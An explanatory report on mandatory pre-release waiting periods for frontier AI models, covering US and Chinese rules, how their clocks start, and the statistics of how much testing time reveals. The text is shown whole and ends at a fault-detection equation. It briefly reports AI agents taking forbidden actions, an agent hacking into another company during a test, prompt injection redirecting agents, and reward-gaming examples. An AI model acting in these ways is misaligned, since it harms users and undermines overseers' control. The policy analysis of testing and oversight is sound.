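# Mandatory Delays Before Releasing AI Systems and Their Effect on Accidents

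## What a release delay is and what counts as an accident

A release delay is a rule that makes the developer of an AI system wait a minimum time between finishing the system and releasing it. Release means making the system available outside the company that built it, whether to a few selected partners or to the public. These proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Supporters expect that a few more weeks for testing, or for others to prepare, will reduce accidents once people start using the system.

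No study appears to have measured whether that happens, so anyone arguing for or against a mandatory delay has to rely on arithmetic, evidence from industries that already have waiting periods, and AI developers' reports about models they held back.

Writers use several names for a release delay. "Waiting period" and "pre-release review" are common. A US executive order of June 2026 lets developers volunteer a model for government inspection for up to 30 days. TechTarget called this a "review period", and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) called it a "government access period". An access window is a stretch of time before release in which a government or an outside tester can examine the model. Sexton, in *Check Before Launch*, calls for "mandatory vetting" and compares AI models with cars and medicines. "Latency restriction"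 is rarely used and could confuse readers, because latency in computing usually means the time a system takes to respond. The choice of name matters a little, because "review" implies that somebody looks at the model during the wait, while a bare waiting period guarantees only that time passes.

### From training to general release

A frontier model typically goes through training, testing, internal use, partner access and general release, roughly in that order. Anthropic described these steps in unusual detail in its 2026 system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company trained the model on a large body of text and other data, then adjusted its behaviour in post-training. Along the way, staff saved snapshots and tested several of them, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Outside groups, including government bodies,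 also tested the model. Early results worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) before allowing widespread use by staff. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, but did not release it generally.

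That makes six weeks between first internal use and first release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give about six months for GPT-4 and think that more recent models have probably had less. For GPT-5 they cite only an outside tester's three weeks of access, though OpenAI may have tested it privately for longer. A 30-day rule would have delayed GPT-4 or Mythos Preview only if the 30 days had started later than first internal use, for example when the developer settled on a final version.

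Other companies split the steps differently. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted its use for a period before letting staff use it widely as a coding agent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the first outside users were businesses, which were to use their early access to fix vulnerabilities. Google describes moving from internal testing to trusted testers and then to a small share of its users, sometimes country by country. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Google as one of seven developers that disclose their release stages.

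The steps overlap, so it is hard to say when a model is finished. Testing starts during training and continues during internal use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a model may change significantly in the last 20 business days before release, so outside testers may test something rather different from what the public gets. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the difficulty to product law, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins and imposes duties when a product enters the market. A release delay needs an event that triggers the waiting period, and the development process does not supply an obvious one.

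Researchers also disagree about what to call the stage before release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that this excludes heavy internal use of publicly available models, and prefers the term "unreleased models" for those available only to the developer. Internal use of a finished or nearly finished system matters most for a release delay, because the developer can keep using the system every day during the delay. Whether a rule permits this depends on its wording. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 US and EU legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release. A statute that requires a wait "before deployment" therefore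 might or might not stop employees from using the model.

### Three things that are not release delays

A release delay differs from a pause in training, which stops or limits work on the next system. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggest that companies could hold off training more powerful systems until the ones already in use have proven safe over time. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the Centre for Future Generations, likewise argues that states should intervene before anyone develops a dangerous system. Under a release delay, the developer can train a stronger model while the current one waits for release, so a delay by itself does little to limit which systems exist inside the laboratory.

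A release delay sets how long a developer must wait before releasing a system, and may apply whatever the tests show. A release standard instead lets the developer release the system once it passes stated tests, however long that takes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a US framework that sets a deadline but requires no particular test result. A government centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if the deadline passes before the evaluation is finished. By contrast, a draft bill that Anthropic has put to US lawmakers would let the government block a model only if it found a foreseeable and imminent risk of very large harm, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A model without such a finding would face no fixed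 wait.

The word "delay" also appears in headlines when a legislature postpones the date an AI law takes effect. This postpones companies' duties under the law but does not delay the release of their products. If anything, it lets systems reach users with fewer checks, which is nearly the opposite of a release delay's purpose.

### Accidents and misuse

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early definition of accidents in machine learning as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI ...". The paper treats privacy, security, fairness and economic effects as separate subjects. More loosely, an accident happens when a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results.

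Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, and used an office-cleaning robot to illustrate.

- The designer may write down the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route, or, if the reward is for seeing no mess, switches off its own vision.
- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. The robot cannot ask the staff about every stray object, so it might throw away somebody's phone.
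- The objective may be right and the training inadequate. A robot that learned its job in an office may behave dangerously on a factory floor.

Extra testing time is more likely to reveal some of these accidents than others. Testers who keep the robot in the office for another month will probably see it break a vase, but they could keep it there for a year without learning what it does in a factory.

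The 2016 definition depends on what the designer intended, which suits a machine with one job. People use general-purpose models for their own purposes, so the definition must also consider what users intend. An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended, and misuse is harm that a user intended. Hendrycks and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, calling malicious use intentional and organisational risks accidental. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers cleaning up code mistakenly reversed the sign of a training reward. Overnight, a model meant to write uplifting text learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. This accident happened during training, without any release.

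Some cases are hard to classify. An AI agent may take an action that its instructions forbid, without anyone telling it to. Delaney and colleagues call this "autonomous AI misbehavior" and exclude ordinary errors, such as wrong code on a task that is too hard for the model. Both are accidents by the test of human intention. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page and somebody else's agent follows them. This is misuse, even though the account holder meant no harm, because the attacker did mean harm and is in effect using the system.

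The distinction between accidents and misuse matters because much of the policy argument in 2026 is about cyberattacks, which are misuse. A delay that gives software makers time to fix their products could help a good deal against attackers but do very little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, so each effect needs its own evidence.

Counting accidents is harder than defining them. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the whole duty depends on how that term is interpreted. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a US precedent in which officials still haven't settled which cyber incidents count as "critical", four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them. The 2025 transparency index also found that companies share little data on how people use their models.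 So for most systems, outsiders can't calculate an accident rate, because they know neither the number of accidents nor the number of uses.

### The arithmetic of waiting

The accident rate is the number of accidents per use of a system. Exposure is the number of uses, or of people affected, over a period. Together they give an accounting identity:

expected accidents = accident rate × uses per day × days in use

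The product of the last two terms is the exposure. If the rate or the amount of use changes over time, one calculates the full product for each day and adds the results. The identity is true by definition, so it is not evidence that a delay works, but it does show the two places where a delay could act.

In an example with invented numbers, a system is used half a million times a day and causes two accidents per million uses, or one accident a day on average. It stays in service for two years. A rule delays its release by 30 days.

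| Case | Accidents in the first 365 days after the system is finished | Accidents over two years of service |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 365 | 730 |
| 30-day delay, nothing fixed | 335 | 730 |
| 30-day delay, fixes remove a fifth of the accident rate | 268 | 584 |

If the developer fixes nothing during the delay, the first year has 30 fewer accidents, but those 30 happen at the end of the system's service instead, because it also retires 30 days later. If the developer uses the delay to cut the accident rate by a fifth, the first year has 97 fewer accidents, 30 because of the late start and 67 because of the fixes. Over the full two years, there are 146 fewer accidents, all because of the fixes. An official who counted only first-year accidents would see a fall in both cases and might credit the rule with preventing accidents that it had only postponed.

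The accident rate depends on the surroundings as well as the model. A hospital that trains its staff before a system arrives may have fewer accidents even if the model is unchanged, so preparation by people other than the developer can also bring a lasting reduction.

The example assumes that the system is used for two years whenever it starts. If a successor replaces it on a fixed date, the delay permanently removes 30 days of exposure. But people usually keep using the previous model during a delay, so the effect depends on how the two models' accident rates compare. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose real accidents followed that ratio, with two per million uses on the new model and four on the old. A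 30-day delay would then mean 60 accidents on the old model instead of 30 on the new one, so a delay in which nobody fixed anything would increase accidents. The assumption is generous, because a flag in a simulation is not an accident. OpenAI itself cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The identity also counts a deleted file and a disaster as one accident each. Multiplying by the average harm per accident fixes this in theory, but the largest harms are so rare that a few months of data would provide almost no information about them. Anthropic's own compliance framework, for example, describes catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths from a single incident or a billion dollars of damage.

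### What a delay has to account for

Anyone proposing a release delay should be able to say what testers will find during the delay, what others will prepare in that time, which problems the delay will miss, and what people will lose by waiting.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that evaluators with little time can use basic prompting and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) to find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough picture of the model's capabilities. More time gives more assurance, but it also means more work for the developer and possibly a later release. Time before release can also be used for preparation. Partners received Mythos Preview early so that they could strengthen cyber defences, which testers inside Anthropic could not have done for them.

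Mythos Preview is also the best available example of what a wait can miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the 24-hour review, once staff were using the model under monitoring. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic describes the final one as greatly improved. The later weeks revealed problems that a single day had not, which could support longer waits, but only if people use the model during them. The incidents also happened before release, when a release delay offers no protection. Other flaws take far longer to surface. Hendrycks and colleagues cite KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, in which researchers eventually found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

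The losses fall partly on businesses that build on frontier models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that a 30-day government review, followed by a phase for trusted partners, could delay new capabilities for everyone else, though most of those businesses would face the same wait. The wait is less evenly shared when a model is late in only one region. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that 11% of model releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. In one case, the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which ranked as the strongest model available at the time.

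## The rules proposed so far and how their clocks work

Politicians in Washington have proposed waits of 21, 30, 45 and 90 days for frontier models, but these numbers are hard to compare because they can be maximums or minimums. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gives the government at most 30 days with a model before release, and allows developers to give it no time at all. A bill that Senator Mark Warner tried to pass in September would give it at least 45 days. China has required a check before release since 2023 but sets no number of days.

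| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Length | Binding? | Main worry of its backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | In force since August 2023 | No set number of days | Yes | What AI services tell the public |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 | At most 30 days | No | Cyberattacks |
| Secure AI Development Act (S.5061) | Before the Senate since July 2026 | At least 21 days | Yes, if it passes | Foreign adversaries and malicious users |
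| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Stopped in the Senate on 29 September 2026 | At least 45 days | Yes, if it passes | Runaway AI agents |

Only the two bills are release delays in the strict sense, and Congress has passed neither.

### Five choices

A release delay needs a trigger, the event that starts the clock. The trigger could be the end of training, the first day of internal use, or the day the developer hands the model to a government office. Warner's bills require the developer to give access to the model at least a set number of days before release. This has the same effect as starting the clock at the handover, and the developer chooses the handover date.

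A rule usually adds less delay than its length suggests, because developers spend some of that time testing anyway. If a developer would have taken *t* days to get from the trigger to release without any rule, a rule of *L* days adds

added delay = *L* − *t*, or zero if *t* is larger than *L*.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to partners 42 days after first using it internally. The table below shows how much delay rules of different lengths would have added. In the middle column, the clock starts on the first day of internal use. In the last column, it starts when the company settles on a final version, an assumed 14 days before release.

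| Required wait | Added delay, clock starts at first internal use | Added delay, clock starts at final version |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 0 days | 16 days |
| 45 days | 3 days | 31 days |
| 90 days | 48 days | 76 days |

A 45-day rule with the early trigger would have delayed Anthropic less than a 21-day rule with the late one, so the number of days means little until the drafters have chosen the trigger. An early trigger shortens the delay for the developer, but testers then spend much of the wait testing a model that is still changing.

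That raises the question of whether to freeze the model while the clock runs. Without a freeze, late changes are especially awkward for short waits. A model may still change during the 20 business days (28 calendar days) before release, so a 21-day wait would fall entirely within that period.

A strict freeze has the opposite fault, because the developer cannot repair what the testers find, so the wait mostly postpones accidents. If testers find a flaw on day 20 of a 30-day wait, the fix takes five days, and any change restarts the clock, release moves from day 30 to day 55. The developer can avoid the 25-day delay by releasing the flawed model on day 30 and patching it while the public uses it. Drafters could allow safety fixes and forbid other changes, but somebody would then have to judge which changes are only fixes.

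Drafters also have to decide who gets access during the wait, and to what. If nobody outside gets access, only the developer's staff can learn anything. A tester who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run and modify it on separate computers, while a tester with a connection to the developer's servers can only send it tasks and read the results. Testers may also miss problems outside their speciality. For example, an intelligence agency looking for hacking ability may never check how often a model deletes the wrong file.

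A rule must also specify what ends the wait. If time alone ends it, the developer may release the model the day after the deadline, whatever the testers have found. If the wait ends only when an authority is satisfied, the rule is really a release standard or a licence. A rule can also combine the two. A deadline for the evaluator, as in the US framework that the Institute for Security and Technology discusses, keeps a slow evaluator from holding up a model. A rule that required both a minimum wait and a satisfactory result would make the developer wait for as long as a slow evaluator took.

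Finally, the drafters must decide which systems and updates the rule covers. It could cover systems above a certain amount of computing power or a certain test score, or any service offered to the public. Updates are harder to decide on, because making every update wait also delays safety patches. In the earlier invented example, a model caused one accident a day on average. If a patch could prevent a fifth of those accidents, delaying it for 45 days would lead to nine avoidable accidents on average. If updates are exempt, a developer could release a modest model after the full wait and add most of its new abilities a week later.

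### Two approaches from 2023

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that companies train nothing stronger until existing systems have proven safe. The clock would start when people began using the existing system and stop when that system had a good enough safety record. The rule would apply to the next generation of models and limit training as well as release.

The idea relates more directly to accidents than most later proposals, because the evidence would come from actual use. But someone would have to decide how long the record must be, and outsiders could rarely check it. The proposal also doesn't protect users of the first system while the record builds up.

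China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the service to the public. The process starts when the provider files and ends when the regulator accepts the filing. The rules don't cover companies that use a model only internally. They set no minimum wait, so a filing could in principle take a week or most of a year, and the delay can't be compared directly with the 30 or 45 days in the American proposals.

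The James Madison Institute, a US think tank, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say. The description comes from an opinion piece warning Washington against vetting models in advance, so the institute has a reason to put the point strongly. Still, political content is a central concern of a rule that selects services for their influence on public opinion. A service could satisfy the regulator on political content and still give dangerous advice about a gas boiler.

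### The US executive order

The US government was already testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements before the order. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 deals. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

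At about the same time, the White House was considering a stricter rule. An early draft of an executive order would have made review before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A draft that reached Trump in May gave the government 90 days for review. He pulled it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* lists the length of the review among his concerns. The order he signed in June made review voluntary and shortened it to 30 days.

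*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to design, within 60 days, a framework under which participating developers could do the following.

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets the threshold in consultation with other officials, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
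2. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the partners that will have early access.

The 30 days are therefore counted back from the day the developer releases the model to partners. The order sets no length for the partner stage that follows and no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. It also doesn't require the developer to freeze the model, so the government might well be reviewing a version that will keep changing for weeks.

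The order does not require developers to delay a release. It states that the section on frontier models does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) likewise reported that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. A developer that offers three days of access, or none, breaks no rule. The order therefore creates a voluntary access window rather than a 30-day delay.

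The 60 days ran out on 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that month that the framework was complete, but the White House did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

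Because the finished framework is secret, outsiders can't assess it against the five choices. They can't tell whether changing a model restarts the clock or whether an update counts as a new model. No company or agency appears to have confirmed that any model has gone through the framework, so there is no result to examine.

### What the government did with three models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to take a much more forceful step. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes what followed. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, and later descriptions mention a narrow jailbreak, a way around a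 model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Eighteen days of private negotiation led to a partial restoration of Mythos 5.

That was a withdrawal, since people were already using the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is closer to a release delay. The company had planned an open launch for 26 June, but at the government's request it began that day with a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence, in which the general public waited at least twelve days.

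OpenAI had a launch date for GPT-5.6, so the delay can be measured against a real plan. The wait began on that date, had no fixed length, and ended twelve days later when the government agreed. It covered only one model, and selected partners kept their access. The account contains nothing about faults found or fixed during the wait, so the effect on accidents is unknown.

Whether OpenAI had a free choice is disputed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of the administration, argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and that the programme is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, similarly calls the order a de facto involuntary system of preapproval. OpenAI spoke only of a request, so the pressure is inferred from the timing, though the inference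 is fairly plausible. Both episodes happened before the government finished its framework, so they can't show how it operates now.

If these critics are right, the 30-day limit matters less than it seems, because a developer that fears an order to withdraw its model may wait until officials are satisfied, even if that takes longer than 30 days. The rule would then work something like a licensing requirement with no published standard.

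### Senator Warner's two bills

Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has twice proposed a binding wait. In July, his office announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require the most advanced models to be tested in a secure environment before deployment (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before it enters "interstate or foreign commerce", according to the law firm King & Spalding in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

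This wait would end automatically after 21 days. King & Spalding note that the bill would require neither government approval nor any repairs. If the NSA discovered a serious flaw on day 10, the developer could still release the model unchanged when the wait ended, although the discovery might shame the developer into acting or lead the government to use some other power.

The bill requires developers to give the government more. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists the model's weights and details of how it runs, and sets fines of at least $100,000 for each day a model is available in breach of the rule. A developer that released a model 21 days early would owe $2.1 million at the minimum rate. A company with billions of dollars in revenue might accept that, unless the authorities set the fine far above the minimum.

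The trigger is open to some interpretation. The word "commerce" probably doesn't cover employees using a model inside the company, so internal use could continue throughout the wait. A preview for a few paying customers probably counts. It is less clear whether an unpaid trial with partners does, and releases often begin that way.

In September, Warner put forward a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* lists fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim as co-sponsors. The bill would more than double the wait, to at least 45 days, and a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would get access instead of the NSA. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would also need safety plans and would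 have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

The board could also set enforceable technical standards and security controls, so a developer could wait the full 45 days and still be in breach of a standard. A tester's finding has no automatic consequence under the July bill, but under the September bill it could matter if it showed that the developer had broken one of the board's rules. The effect would depend largely on what rules the board wrote and how quickly it could enforce them.

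Incident reporting also covers faults that appear only after release, which the July bill's wait cannot catch. The board would hear of such a fault within a month and could look for it in the next model. Over several releases, this might prevent more accidents than the first 45 days of waiting do, but no one has been able to test that yet.

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a request that a single objection defeats (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and presented AI development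 as a race with China.

Most of Cruz's objections concern who would hold power over developers. Roll Call reports no complaint from him about the 45-day waiting period, and he said he shared concerns about AI safety. He is working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. A compromise could therefore keep a waiting period and change who supervises it, but the argument about China applies to any rule that slows American companies.

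Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing, though Belmore reports that he expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November. Schatz wants the Senate to take up the subject in the session after the elections, or sooner if there is a catastrophe. At least one Republican, Senator Josh Hawley, favours compulsory testing, and he called for it on national security grounds on the day that Cruz objected. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require models above a set amount of computing power to be tested before release.

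### Rules against misuse and rules against accidents

The executive order mainly targets misuse. Its benchmark measures cyber capabilities, it sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate software patches, and it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI partly as a strategic asset and partly as a new means of attack. Infosecurity Magazine links the order to Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed officials.

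Because of this focus, an agent that often misreads instructions and wipes its users' files could fall below the threshold if it is poor at hacking, while an otherwise very reliable model that excels at hacking would come under review. Hacking ability and accident risk are likely to overlap somewhat, since an agent that can break into computers can also do so unasked, but the benchmark does not measure how often that happens.

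The 21-day wait in Warner's July bill also mostly serves national security. His office presented the bill as protection against foreign adversaries and malicious actors, and the NSA is an obvious choice of tester for that purpose. The bill's other provisions include incident databases and a risk board at the US standards agency, which could collect evidence about accidents.

By September, Warner's argument had shifted towards accidents. In a Reuters interview in The Straits Times, *'I'm not a doomer'*, he dismissed talk of human extinction as "over the top" but worried that swarms of AI agents might "jump the fence" and take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. That would be an accident if nobody had told the agents to do it. He found Klobuchar and Cruz's bill well-intentioned but too focused on reporting after an incident, and said Congress couldn't wait for one before working out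 how to respond.

Much of this concern stems from an accident that a release delay is poorly suited to prevent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked into another company during a security test. This happened during the developer's own testing, which would continue during a 45-day wait and might even increase. The bill's safety plans and security controls could address such an accident more directly than the wait.

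### How many days

Trump shortened the wait from 90 days to 30 within a few weeks, while Warner lengthened his from 21 days to 45 within about two months. The published accounts of these measures include political and commercial reasons for shorter or longer waits, but no estimate of how many faults testers would find in the additional time.

The July bill would give the NSA about as much time as the outside tester had with GPT-5. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, so a 90-day rule that started early in that period would not have delayed the release.

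A rough calculation gives the safety improvement needed to offset the accidents added by a longer wait. Suppose the new model has one accident a day, as in the earlier example, and people use an older model with two accidents a day until the new one is released. Suppose also that a successor replaces the new model 730 days after its completion, whatever the rule. Extending the wait from 30 to 45 days keeps people on the older model for 15 more days, which means 30 accidents in that period instead of 15. The new model then has 685 days of service left. To make up for the 15 additional accidents, the longer wait must lower the new model's accident rate by 2.2% beyond what the first 30 days achieved.

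These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the old and new models are equally safe, the extra 15 days cause no additional accidents, and any additional fix is a gain. If the new model is far safer, the fixes have to be much larger to justify the delay. In either case, the argument for 45 days over 30 depends on what testers can find in the fifth and sixth weeks that they missed in the first four, and on whether the rule lets the developer fix it.

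## How many faults extra testing time finds

A release delay can lower the accident rate only through what people do during it. For developers, that mostly means testing the model and fixing the faults they find. The benefit of an extra week depends on how many tests people run in it and how many faults earlier testing missed.

Statistical methods can estimate how many faults extra testing time finds when the tests resemble ordinary use. Most of the inputs to the calculations below are invented, so the results illustrate how testing works and do not forecast how any real model would perform.

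### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose testers hold *n* conversations with a model and nothing goes wrong. If each conversation has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5% when *pn* reaches about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

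3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, testers would see a run without failures at most one time in 20.

The imaginary system in the first section caused two accidents per million uses. Testers who ran 50,000 conversations a day would complete 1.5 million in 30 days. They would expect to see three accidents, but would have a 5% chance of seeing none. Even if they saw none, the system would cause 200 accidents a day if the public then used it 100 million times a day.

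| Days without a failure | Test conversations | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 700,000 | 4.3 per million | about 430 |
| 21 | 1,050,000 | 2.9 per million | about 290 |
| 30 | 1,500,000 | 2.0 per million | 200 |
| 45 | 2,250,000 | 1.3 per million | 133 |
| 90 | 4,500,000 | 0.7 per million | 67 |

The last four lengths come from the proposals in Washington, and the 14-day row is for comparison. The true number of failures may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test results alone cannot establish that. The limit also falls more slowly as the wait gets longer. Extending the wait from 30 to 45 days lowers it by 67 failures a day, but lowering it by another 67 takes 45 more days. Testers would need 300 million clean conversations to lower the limit to one failure a day, which would take them more than 16 years,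 although the public would hold that many conversations in three days.

The choice of 95% confidence also matters. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, points out that the same failure-free run can support a claim of a lower failure rate if the claim is made with less confidence. After 4,602 uses without a failure, one can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, or 50% confident that it is below about one in 6,700. Similarly, the 30 clean days in the table could be described as allowing 307 failures a day at 99% confidence, or 46 at 50%. A rule requiring evidence of safety would need to set both the failure rate and the confidence level, or developers could pick the combination that sounded best.

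An older paper reaches a similar result from a different starting point. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, imagine an observer who begins with no idea how reliable a program is and then watches it run for a period *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that the program runs for a further period *t* without failing is

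*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run without failure for some period has an even chance of doing so for another period of the same length. In the example, 30 days of testing cover as many conversations as about 22 minutes of public use, and 90 days cover as many as about 65 minutes. After 30 days of testing without a failure, the observer should therefore expect an even chance of a first failure within about 22 minutes of release. After 90 days without one, the figure is about 65 minutes. Both figures assume that the public uses the system at the full rate from the start.

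Testers know at least how the previous model behaved, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a good record adds less confidence than one might hope. If a method has succeeded in all *n* attempts, and the observer began with no opinion about its reliability, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer with ten safe releases, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next release is unsafe. The calculation also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but developers usually release a frontier model because it differs from them.

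Repairs complicate the count. If testers find a failure on day 20 of a 30-day wait and the developer takes five days to fix it, the repaired model gets only five days of testing. The 250,000 clean conversations from those five days would be consistent with 1,200 failures a day. This calculation somewhat understates the evidence, because the first 20 days of testing still provide a good deal of information about whatever the fix didn't change, though nobody can be sure what that is. Littlewood and Strigini note that most statistical models of testing assume perfect fixes, while in practice a bad fix can make a system much less reliable. They see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired system for a long time.

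### More testers or more days

The rule of three depends only on the number of trials, regardless of how long they take. Twice as many testers can complete in 15 days the number of trials that the original testers complete in 30. Three times as many can complete in 30 days what the original testers would need 90 days to do. A tester who holds 500 conversations a day reaches 45,000 in 90 days, fewer than the larger team holds in one day.

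Lawmakers could therefore get the evidence of a 90-day wait by requiring 4.5 million test conversations and letting the developer decide how quickly to run them. Developers would probably prefer this, since computing power costs them less than a three-month delay. Requiring a number of conversations works less well when a single test takes a long time, such as having an agent manage a project for two weeks, or when testers need days to think about a surprising result.

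Somebody also has to notice the failures. People can't read 50,000 conversations a day, so software would have to do most of the checking. If it missed half the failures, 30 days with no detected failures would be consistent with 400 failures a day instead of 200. In one of Littlewood's calculations, an observer begins 99.6% confident that a system meets its target, sees more than 17,000 tests without a failure, and ends up only 66.8% confident, because the long run without failures makes the observer suspect that the checking is broken. Littlewood was not sure this would happen in practice but did not think it could be ruled out.

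The rule of three also requires the tests to be a random sample of real use, which red-teaming is not, because red-teamers pick the conversations they think are most likely to go wrong.

Suppose that an agent deletes the wrong files only when it lacks a permission and the user tells it to finish anyway. If this situation comes up in one conversation in 10,000, and the agent then makes the mistake one time in 1,000, the accident occurs once in ten million ordinary conversations. Testers who sample 50,000 conversations a day at random would need 200 days on average to see it. Red-teamers who set up the situation repeatedly would need about 1,000 attempts, or half an hour at the same pace, but they could do this only if they thought of the situation.

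A longer delay gives red-teamers more chances to think of the right test. Researchers found the weakness in the Go program KataGo because they went looking for it. But if red-teamers find nothing, that result can't easily be converted into accidents per day, because nobody knows how much harder their questions were than ordinary ones. If they do find a fault, they still don't know how often users will encounter it.

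### How quickly testers run out of faults

With a new frontier model, testers will usually find plenty of faults, and the more useful question is how fast the supply runs down. Software engineers have built many models of this. One of the simplest is the Goel-Okumoto model, which assumes that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still there. If *m* is the number found by time *t*,

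d*m*/d*t* = *b*(*a* − *m*).

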